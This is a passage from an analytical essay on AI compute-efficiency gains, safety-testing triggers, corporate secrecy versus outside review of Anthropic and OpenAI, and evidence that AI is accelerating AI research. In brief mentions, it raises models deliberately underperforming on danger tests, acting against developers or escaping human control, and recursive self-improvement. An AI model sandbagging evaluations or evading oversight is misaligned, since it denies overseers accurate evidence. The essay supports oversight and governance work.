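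Direct evidence of a dangerous ability can also lead to more tests, regardless of compute. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary signs that Astra, a then-unreleased model, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's framework. OpenAI ran more tests, and two weeks later its *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, the first time the company had given it to any model. By then OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026).

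### Why effective compute was hard to use

The main reason Anthropic gave for its 2026 rewrite, that no developer can make the industry safe alone, was unrelated to effective compute. But effective compute also had problems that would have made it hard to keep as a measure.

The largest problem is post-training. Davidson and colleagues' conversions showed that the same technique can have the same effect as multiplying training compute by thousands on one kind of task and no effect on another. To get a single K, a company would have to average such figures, and the result would depend almost entirely on which tasks it included. The problem grew as developers moved more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

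Scale dependence is a less serious problem here than in historical studies. Comparing the transformer with older networks meant extending a curve by about five orders of magnitude. Anthropic compared each model with the last one it had fully tested, so it had to extend the old curve by little more than a factor of 4 before it ran the tests again and set a new baseline.

Outsiders, however, could not check the result without the old model's scaling curve, the new model's losses and the weight of each dataset. Kaplan notes that companies rarely share pretraining loss data. Publishing K alone would not have let outsiders verify it, and could have helped competitors. A rival who estimated that Anthropic had doubled its physical compute could infer from a K of 4.2 that the company had also achieved a 2.1x efficiency gain.

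This conflict also affects the newer risk reports. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report also relied substantially on non-public evidence. Replacing effective compute with a written argument has therefore not made the company's judgements much easier to verify.

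Finally, a dangerous ability may appear suddenly while K rises smoothly. In 2024, Anthropic cited smooth improvement as reassurance when it explained the missing buffer. By August 2026, its *Risk Report* (2026) listed the possibility of sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models. If an ability can go from absent to dangerous within a 4x step, a 4x trigger comes too late, and so does any other rule that waits for a set amount of general progress.

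### The case for keeping an early warning

These problems are reasons not to use effective compute as the only trigger, but they don't show that a company should stop tracking it. Developers already record loss during pretraining, and Kaplan says loss can forecast how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. An early warning gives staff time to prepare tests and safeguards. This matters most for abilities that could do harm before release, such as acting autonomously inside the company or deceiving testers, and for models that a capable attacker might steal.

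Effective compute also reflects progress that a FLOP count misses, as with the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 on fewer than 10^26 operations. Such a model can seem no larger than its predecessor when measured in physical compute, whereas K would rise with every efficiency gain in pretraining.

The measure can help check whether the danger tests are working. If K has risen to 4 but scores on those tests have barely moved, the model's new abilities may be in areas the tests don't cover. But the Frontier Model Forum warns that unexpectedly low scores can also mean that the tests are faulty or that the model is deliberately underperforming. Without a separate estimate of how capable the model should be, testers have no reason to find a low score surprising.

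A false alarm takes perhaps a couple of weeks of testing, which is small compared with the harm of missing a dangerous model. Companies therefore have reason to use several triggers at once and run full tests when any one of them is met. The triggers would be a K of 4 in pretraining, a fixed number of months, a major change in post-training, and a set rise on an index of finished models' abilities.

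A capability index would cover some of what K leaves out. On the scale of Ho, Denain and colleagues, four times the training compute adds about 0.23 to capability. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 apart, so a trigger set at every 0.23 gain would have required four full assessments in the 29 months between their releases. The conversion from compute to capability is uncertain, and the number of assessments ranges from three to seven depending on which family of Llama models is used to estimate it. That is accurate enough for deciding when to test, because even three would mean a full assessment about every ten months.

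Outside checking may also become easier. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access similar to an employee's. They could look at the scaling curve, confirm that K had passed 4, and report whether the company had run the tests, without publishing the curve.

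## How companies keep efficiency gains secret, and what that protects

A trained model's parameters, usually called its weights, fill a large file. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at 8 bits each, and copying them over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes an hour and a half. A company can protect such a file by keeping it on a few machines and watching its network for large transfers. Neither precaution helps much with a compute multiplier, which may be an idea that somebody can remember. The Chinchilla result, for example, comes down to training a model a quarter of the size on four times as much text.

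In an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Amodei said that some of the secrets behind training a model like Claude 2 are "like a one line equation" and others are more complicated. Better data is probably one of the complicated ones, because a filtered text collection is a huge file and the software that produced it is hard to memorise. In Patel and Han's small training runs, newer text saved more compute than newer recipes did (12.0x against 3.7x), so a spy who memorised every equation might still miss the larger gain.

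### What a stolen gain is worth

A developer with N chips that obtains a multiplier of M can do the work of M × N chips using the old method. The theft is worth

(M − 1) × N extra chips

Suppose a developer has 10,000 H100 chips and can't get more. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day training run gives it 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it steals a technique that makes training three times as efficient, the same run is worth about 10^26 FLOP of effective compute, as if it had another 20,000 chips. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were worth around $1 billion, and at that rate the extra 20,000 would cost about $400 million. A company under export controls might be unable to buy them at any price.

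If efficiency improves 4x a year, a 3x gain is worth about nine and a half months of progress. At the 2.7x a year estimated in the 2024 regression, it is worth 13 months.

Stolen weights can be used immediately, while a stolen method still requires a training run, which Epoch AI estimates would take perhaps three months. But the weights provide only one model, which soon falls behind, while the method improves every later model and most of the experiments used to develop those models.

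A developer that steals a 3x method may not get the full gain, because its own improvements may already fix part of the same weakness and some gains shrink in smaller runs. If a gain grows with the fourth root of compute, as in the earlier example of a steeper scaling curve, a method worth 3x to the leader is worth only 0.95x, a slight loss, to a developer training with a hundredth of the compute.

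### Limiting who knows each gain

In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Amodei said Anthropic tells employees about a compute multiplier only if they need to know, so very few people could leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. Amodei said the company had introduced this practice over the previous few months, and compared it to how intelligence services and resistance cells work. If everyone in a company of 1,000 knew every secret, Amodei argued, the company would be certain to have both a leaker and a spy.

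A simple calculation supports this. Assume that each employee who knows a secret has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that it gets out is

1 − 0.995^n

where n is the number of people who know. With 1,000 people the chance is 99%, and with 20 it is about 10%. Now suppose the company has ten gains of 1.2x, and a different group of 20 people knows each one. The chance that at least one leaks is still 63%. But a single leak gives a rival 1.2x, whereas someone who knew all ten could give away 6.2x. Compartments do more to limit the damage from leaks than to prevent them altogether.

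Anthropic published a fuller but non-binding description of its security plans in October 2024. The plans included several clearance levels and separate permissions for each role, to protect sensitive material that explicitly included training techniques and hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training). The company also planned to run an insider-threat programme and monitor access to weights and "high value IP".

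Anthropic's plans for protecting weights were stricter. Employees would need a colleague's approval and a hardware check to get temporary access. The company also planned to plant fake weights to catch intruders. Some of these controls have no equivalent for ideas, because researchers still know what they have learned after their access ends.

Compartments can also hinder research. Gains overlap, so to find out what a new idea adds, a team has to test it on top of the latest recipe. That is hard without using other teams' secret improvements, and whoever assembles the final training run needs to know nearly all of them.

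Amodei encouraged other companies to adopt the same practice. He said a leak of a rival's architecture helps Anthropic in a narrow sense but isn't good for anyone in the long run. Frontier developers also publish less, which limits what rivals learn. Academics had to imitate Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 without knowing the details of its architecture. Open-weight developers still publish, so a secretive company can combine their discoveries with its own.

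### Security standards built around weights

Anthropic's formal security commitments focused more on weights than on methods. Version 2.1 of its safety framework, from March 2025, set security standards for successive AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic said the standards were meant to protect models, "particularly their weights and associated systems", from theft and unauthorised access. "Associated systems" could include training code, but the stated aims of the two higher standards referred to stolen weights.

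| Standard | Attackers it was meant to stop | Notable exclusions |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-2 | Most opportunistic attackers | More determined attackers |
| ASL-3 | Non-state attackers trying to steal weights | States; from May 2025, also all sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders |
| ASL-4 | State-level attackers trying to steal weights | Not yet specified |

Before May 2025, ASL-3 explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 widened that exclusion. An insider who wants the weights still has to get past approvals and monitoring, but passing on a multiplier may take only a conversation, so a standard that excludes sophisticated insiders offers little protection against that route.

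In the 2023 interview, Amodei acknowledged that a state could steal Claude 2's weights if it made this a top priority. Anthropic's goal, not yet reached, was to make an attack cost more than training an equivalent model. Efficiency gains make that goal easier to meet as a model ages. If a model costs $100 million to train and the cost of matching it falls fourfold a year, a thief with the necessary skills could train an equivalent for $25 million a year later. This reasoning doesn't apply to stolen methods, which the thief could also use to train its next model.

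Weights and methods become harder to separate once a model can do AI research. Somebody who stole the model could use it to search for new multipliers, though the search would still require chips. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required at least ASL-4 security for a model able to cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling".

### What outside reviewers could not publish

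METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published in November 2026, is the clearest case of secrecy limiting oversight. METR interviewed staff and had access to metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, the training compute used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. In return, METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

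Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they protected. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore couldn't check one of the main reasons for expecting the acceleration to continue or stop.

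The concern about competitors is plausible for this kind of evidence. Anyone with a company's pretraining losses and training compute can estimate its total multiplier. The total doesn't reveal the company's methods, but a breakdown by area would show rivals where they could still find large gains. Rivals acted quickly on that kind of hint after o1.

By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from an earlier METR review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined the danger that a model might act against its developers. Anthropic could have blocked the review or redacted any part of it, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic may have made no redactions because evidence about misalignment is less useful to competitors. But the review was also relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's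 internal risk report, so there was less confidential material to remove.

The public versions of Anthropic's reports can also omit important doubts. For its review of the February 2026 report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, an internal review, and some results of internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below a factor of two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above two seemed plausible.

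The difference matters because Anthropic's policy refers to a doubling of the pace of progress when it defines its capability threshold for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on the private version, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report had less reason to suspect this. The extra sentence about uncertainty would have revealed no training method, so protecting algorithmic secrets is a weak reason for leaving it out.

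### Parliament's request

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to request the full text of METR's assessment. Anthropic refused on December 4. In the company's letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (2026), Pip White, its head of UK and Ireland, wrote that the withheld information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

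Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and requested a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne recognised the case for not publishing the material but argued that it didn't prevent disclosure to a committee doing essential scrutiny. Byrne added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne rightly distinguishes publication from confidential disclosure. Anthropic had already shown the evidence to METR, so it evidently considers some outside access safe enough. Every extra reader raises the chance of a leak, and a parliamentary committee might not accept the redaction rights that METR accepted. But the committee doesn't need to know how each improvement works to ask whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. A confidential version that included the results but not the methods would meet much of its need.

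Mowshowitz would also have liked fewer redactions, but accepts them as a condition of getting the assessment at all. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, which would stop the company from choosing what to share with legislators.

### OpenAI's decision to publish

By contrast, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining losses of 13 models trained since GPT-3.5 on November 22, 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considers shared safety measures urgent enough to justify publishing them. Pachocki hopes other developers will use the same metric.

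Two days later, METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which discusses how to interpret the sharp recent change in OpenAI's figures and what further data would help. Anyone could compare this interpretation with the original numbers, whereas only people involved in the assessment could see most of METR's best evidence from Anthropic. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

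Publishing a loss reveals less than publishing a method. The loss measures how well a model predicts text, but it doesn't reveal what the developer changed or how much of the improvement came from extra compute. Outsiders can't calculate a multiplier from losses alone because they also need to know how much compute went into each model, which Anthropic considers too sensitive to publish.

Yet Anthropic has released some information of this kind. In December it disclosed details about the training compute of its 2026 models, which showed rivals that they could reach the same level with less compute than many had assumed. Anthropic evidently thought the benefit to public debate justified helping rivals in this way. Its decisions about what to keep secret therefore involve judgement, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome.

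### Whether secrecy buys safety

The safety case for secrecy holds only if a secret lasts long enough to slow others down and the company that keeps it uses the extra time well.

If developers' effective compute grows 20x a year, a secret 3x gain gives a company a lead of about four and a half months. The company could use that time for testing and safeguards without falling behind an otherwise equal rival. Secrecy also helps keep dangerous capabilities away from developers with fewer safeguards, which gives defenders more time to prepare.

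Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents with misaligned models. But a company with a secret multiplier doesn't have to use its lead to improve safety. Amodei says AI companies put efficiency gains straight back into building better models.

Secret methods also spread as researchers gossip, change employers and reconstruct rivals' work from public clues. Epoch AI doubts that this closes a tenfold gap in compute, but it can erase the advantage from a single method. A company that relies on secrecy to stay ahead has to keep finding new gains faster than the old ones spread.

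The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders need the evidence to work out what safe development requires. Cotra argues that proposals for outside evaluators to verify safety commitments are premature given the state of the science. An auditor can certify that a company meets a standard, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. In Cotra's view, safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see.

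METR's assessment supports this argument. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to read it. When evidence is that ambiguous, a trusted evaluator's verdict is a poor substitute for letting other experts examine it.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues for giving a few outsiders deep access, since the company can't publish everything relevant to safety. It says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic is working with METR, SecureBio and Accenture. Several teams looking at the same evidence could catch one another's mistakes if each can see all of it and publish its disagreements.

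Publishing evidence after a delay would also help. Rivals often reconstruct major advances within months, so year-old evidence should usually be less valuable to them, while researchers could still use it to check past judgements. It would come too late to show whether progress is speeding up now. Companies would have to publish current totals to show that, such as each model's loss and training compute, and these would reveal to rivals how efficient they are.

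## Tracking efficiency gains made by AI itself

Frontier developers now use AI models to look for compute multipliers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how engineers began by copying short snippets of code from early chatbots. By mid-2026, the company's agents, models that use tools to carry out long tasks, were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later.

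### The feedback loop

When a model helps find a multiplier, its developer can train a stronger model on the same chips, which can then do more of the next round of research. Anthropic calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and trains its own successor without human help. The company says it has not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

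Economists have a simple equation for growth driven by research, and it fits this case. Let A be the combined multiplier from everything a company has learned since some starting date. Then

growth rate of A = s × L^a × K^(1−a) / A^b

L is research labour, including work done by AI, and K is the compute available for experiments. The exponent a, between 0 and 1, sets how much labour matters compared with compute. The exponent b sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and s is a constant.

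Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, so a is 0.5. Doubling labour then makes progress only 1.41 times as fast, and it takes four times the labour to double the pace, because researchers have more ideas but the same chips to test them on.

A feedback loop forms when labour, L, depends on efficiency, A. If AI adds labour in proportion to A while K stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(0.5−b). With b at 0.3, each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 15%, so progress keeps accelerating. With b at 0.7, each doubling lowers the growth rate by 13%, so growth slows even though AI does more research every year.

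In practice K grows as well. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimates that compute grows about 3x a year, which helps offset new ideas becoming harder to find. But a better training method helps with research only after someone has trained a model with it, and this delay slows progress. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR's November assessment found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

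### Anthropic's threshold

In 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's safety framework defined a threshold calling for special care, AI R&D-5, as the ability to cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", meaning faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic roughly estimated that effective compute grew 35x a year on average from 2018 to 2024. A model would meet the threshold if it compressed two years of such growth into one, for a yearly increase of 35 × 35, or about 1,000x.

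The 2026 versions also refer to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this means progress in the aggregate capability of AI models, not in researchers' productivity. A company whose engineers work twice as fast therefore hasn't necessarily met the threshold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions in the version that took effect in July. First, Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the speedup must plausibly be due to AI automating research, not to faster growth in compute or other inputs. The fastest sustained rate is a harder baseline to beat than a 2018–2024 average because frontier progress had already sped up in 2024 with the first reasoning models.

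Anthropic's public position changed quickly in 2026. In April, the system card (a published safety assessment) for Claude Mythos Preview put AI's effect "well short of" a sustained doubling. In August, the company still denied a doubling, but METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. According to Brinsa, METR calculated an implied speedup of 1.97x from one leading indicator in the private version of the company's report. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the full threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

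### What a doubling requires

If AI speeds up the search for compute multipliers but not the growth of physical compute, the search has to become more than twice as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

If efficiency improves 4x a year and physical compute grows 5x, the combined growth is 20x a year. Doubling that pace means growing 20 × 20, or 400x, a year. If physical compute still grows 5x, efficiency has to improve 80x a year, which is about 3.2 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Under Cotra's own assumptions, the factor is 2 to 3.

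Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so research labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement over time. Cotra's rough guess for autumn 2026 is 10x. Every researcher would have to think, read, write and do everything else ten times faster, which is a much stronger requirement than having ten times the staff.

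Cotra argues that if such a speedup compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. In the growth equation, this requires AI to add labour faster than ideas get harder to find. The doubling must also be real, and the public evidence for it comes mostly from one index.

### The slope of the AECI

If the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute, then

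yearly rise in AECI = c × ln(yearly growth in effective compute)

where c is a constant. Comparing the rise in two periods cancels c, so the test doesn't depend on the size of an AECI point. A slope twice as steep means that two years of earlier progress now fit into one, as in Anthropic's threshold.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa notes that this interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not the choice of models. Estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

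These ratios imply very different efficiency gains. The table assumes that effective compute had been growing 20x a year and that physical compute still grows 5x.

| AECI slope compared with before | Growth in effective compute | Implied efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 27x a year | 5.4x a year |
| 1.4x | 66x a year | 13x a year |
| 1.9x | About 300x a year | 59x a year |
| 2.8x | About 4,400x a year | 880x a year |

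The last row is hard to believe, and even 59x is above the 2x to 50x interval that Ho gave for the whole field in February. The conversion probably becomes unreliable at some point, because reinforcement learning can raise scores with little compute and the index's units may vary in size. The AECI is better evidence that progress has sped up than of how much training costs now fall each year.

### A jump or a steeper line

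Claude Mythos Preview complicates the trend. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model's scores, is named for the size of the jump. One explanation it considers is that Anthropic simply trained a larger model, since leaked information placed Mythos Preview in a new tier above Opus. Its speculative estimate of training compute is around 10^27 FLOP, which would be roughly on the industry's long-term trend but might be above Anthropic's own. If it was above Anthropic's trend, progress could slow again once compute returned to that trend. The estimate may well be too high, given Kaplan's later remark about outside estimates. The analysis also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks.

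dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a page of short forum posts, redrew METR's graph in several ways. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. Mythos Preview is so far ahead of Opus 4.7 that dprkay finds it hard not to assume a one-time jump. But a jump alone doesn't fit the graph. With a jump at Mythos Preview, the line after it is still 1.63 times as steep as the line before.

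dprkay also drew a line through recent models without Mythos and got 34.8 points a year. That pace can't last unless Mythos models speed up too, since the smaller models would soon overtake them. One explanation is that Anthropic now distils Mythos into its smaller models, which lets them catch up. dprkay's best guess is that progress was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

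Including unreleased models strengthens the case for a lasting change. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could use it, so models the company never sold still count. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. With public models alone, a reader could still argue that Mythos Preview was a one-time jump and the underlying rate had not changed.

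The baseline is another weak point. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic had improved relatively slowly for a stretch before late 2025. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4x. METR's two possible explanations are that the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

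### METR's assessment of the cause

METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews but did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the analysis. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked that member's work.

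Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The Associated Press report *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because a program can grade such tasks and a developer can train models on them. METR is uncertain how far the gains extend to open-ended work, such as deciding which experiment to run.

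METR guesses that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was responsible.

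The interviews suggest that AI could have helped by making experiments quicker to implement. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI had contributed. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although staff saw early signs that it soon might.

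### Reasoning training as a rival explanation

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of forum posts begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't require a feedback loop. The best ECI score began rising roughly twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models appeared. Looking at each company separately, nostalgebraist finds that this speedup came from OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change at the time.

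Anthropic's trend also steepened by a factor of about 2, about a year after OpenAI's, and the change is visible in the public ECI even with internal models excluded. Each company has therefore sped up once. If coding agents had added a second doubling to the one from reasoning training, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024, and it isn't. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. nostalgebraist asks why large-scale reasoning training, adopted later, shouldn't also explain Anthropic's speedup.

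This is a serious objection to reading the AECI as evidence of a loop. It explains why the speedup is smaller across all developers than at Anthropic, and it fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It weakens the argument from a lasting change in slope, because OpenAI's trend also stayed steep after 2024.

Nostalgebraist's explanation doesn't rule out a large role for AI by October 2026. Reasoning training could have started the acceleration, and research done by AI could now be sustaining it. METR believes something close to this. Late adoption of reasoning training also wouldn't explain a second acceleration at a company that already had reasoning models. OpenAI's pretraining losses have recently begun to fall faster, and reasoning training doesn't directly lower them, though more compute could. At Anthropic, a further rise in the slope without faster growth in compute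 would favour the feedback loop over nostalgebraist's explanation.

### What eight times as much code implies

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code as in its earlier years, though it cautions that this overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa estimated how much extra research the increase in code could represent, but some colleagues at METR dispute the analysis.

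Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps only with code, and that new code is as valuable as old code. In the simplest version of the model, research output is

Y = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83x.

That formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between coding and other work. Kwa therefore tried other degrees, assuming researchers divide their time to produce the most research.

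| How well coding substitutes for other work | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (elasticity 0.5) | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| Moderately (1.0) | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| Well (2.0) | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| Very well (3.0) | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

If coding is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time elsewhere, so AI must have made coding extremely fast to produce an eightfold rise in code. If coding is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, and a smaller speedup produces the same amount of code. The gain in research is similar in both cases, partly because the eightfold rise happens to be close to 7.4-fold, where the result is least sensitive to the degree of substitution.

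The assumption about quality is less certain. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI, with a central estimate of 1.83 times as much. Dividing the 8-fold rise by 1.83 leaves a 4.4-fold rise. Some of the new code may also matter little. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool for drawing the dependencies between tasks in a project. If AI also helps more with unimportant code than with important code, Kwa's gain per researcher falls to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x.

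A gain per researcher produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. Under this formula, a 2.83x gain in labour speeds up research by 1.77x, and doubling the speed of research takes a 3.5x gain in labour. To double aggregate capability, the search for multipliers has to speed up by more than 2x. If it has to speed up by 2.5 to 3x, the same exponents give a required labour gain of roughly 5 to 7x. Kwa's estimate is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April that it was well short of a doubling.

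### What staff surveys can show

Anthropic also asks its employees how much AI helps them. In March 2026, the median answer was that it quadrupled their output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, taken literally, this would mean AI helps Anthropic as much as having its technical staff do everything four times as fast without AI, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research considered this very unlikely.

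By October the average in informal polls on the company's Slack was about 12x. METR had good reason to treat the polls as very loose evidence. In its 2025 experiment, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic's staff have better models and more practice, but a survey can't show how much of that error has gone away.

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic relied on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. In May METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and its framing made the answers hard to interpret. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one.

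METR's more important criticism was that the argument left out the possibility that AI might greatly speed up research before it could automate research completely. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. It recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning.

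### The measures companies publish

In September 2026 Anthropic published measures of how much of its research is done by AI, how people oversee the agents, and how the company allocates its compute. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data on AI research and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

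The share of research done by AI doesn't translate directly into speed. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old pace, research would go at most five times as fast. The few tasks that still need people can therefore matter more than all the others. Information on oversight helps show whether people still check the agents' work, and data on compute allocation shows how much goes to safety research. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

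Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also includes capability levels for models that could accelerate AI research, but outsiders can't tell from a capability level how fast research is moving. OpenAI has published more direct measurements. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

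Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reports that OpenAI's agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do. This figure measures the quantity of work, not how much of it advances the research. OpenAI warns that overall progress probably won't speed up as much, because research has many potential bottlenecks.

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) groups its measures into inputs, process and outputs. The inputs include spending on agents relative to the cost of human labour, and the outputs include code, experiments and an ECI for OpenAI's own models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, highlights the agents' uneven abilities. They completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex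 coding tasks involving running models. Some researchers used up to $23,000 of computation a day on agents, so money could also become a bottleneck.

*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI's figures are a reason to doubt METR's conclusion about Anthropic. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor had also risen steeply, but experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If AI research agents were doubling the pace at Anthropic, Grendel1209 would expect a clear effect at OpenAI too, since its models are not far behind Anthropic's.

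The growth equation would predict this flat number of experiments if compute for experiments were scarce. Extra labour would then mostly go into preparing and analysing the runs that the chips can support. A flat count doesn't show that progress is flat, because those runs may be better chosen, but it does mean that eight times as much code can come with a far smaller gain in new compute multipliers.

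## Proposals to limit development by pretraining loss

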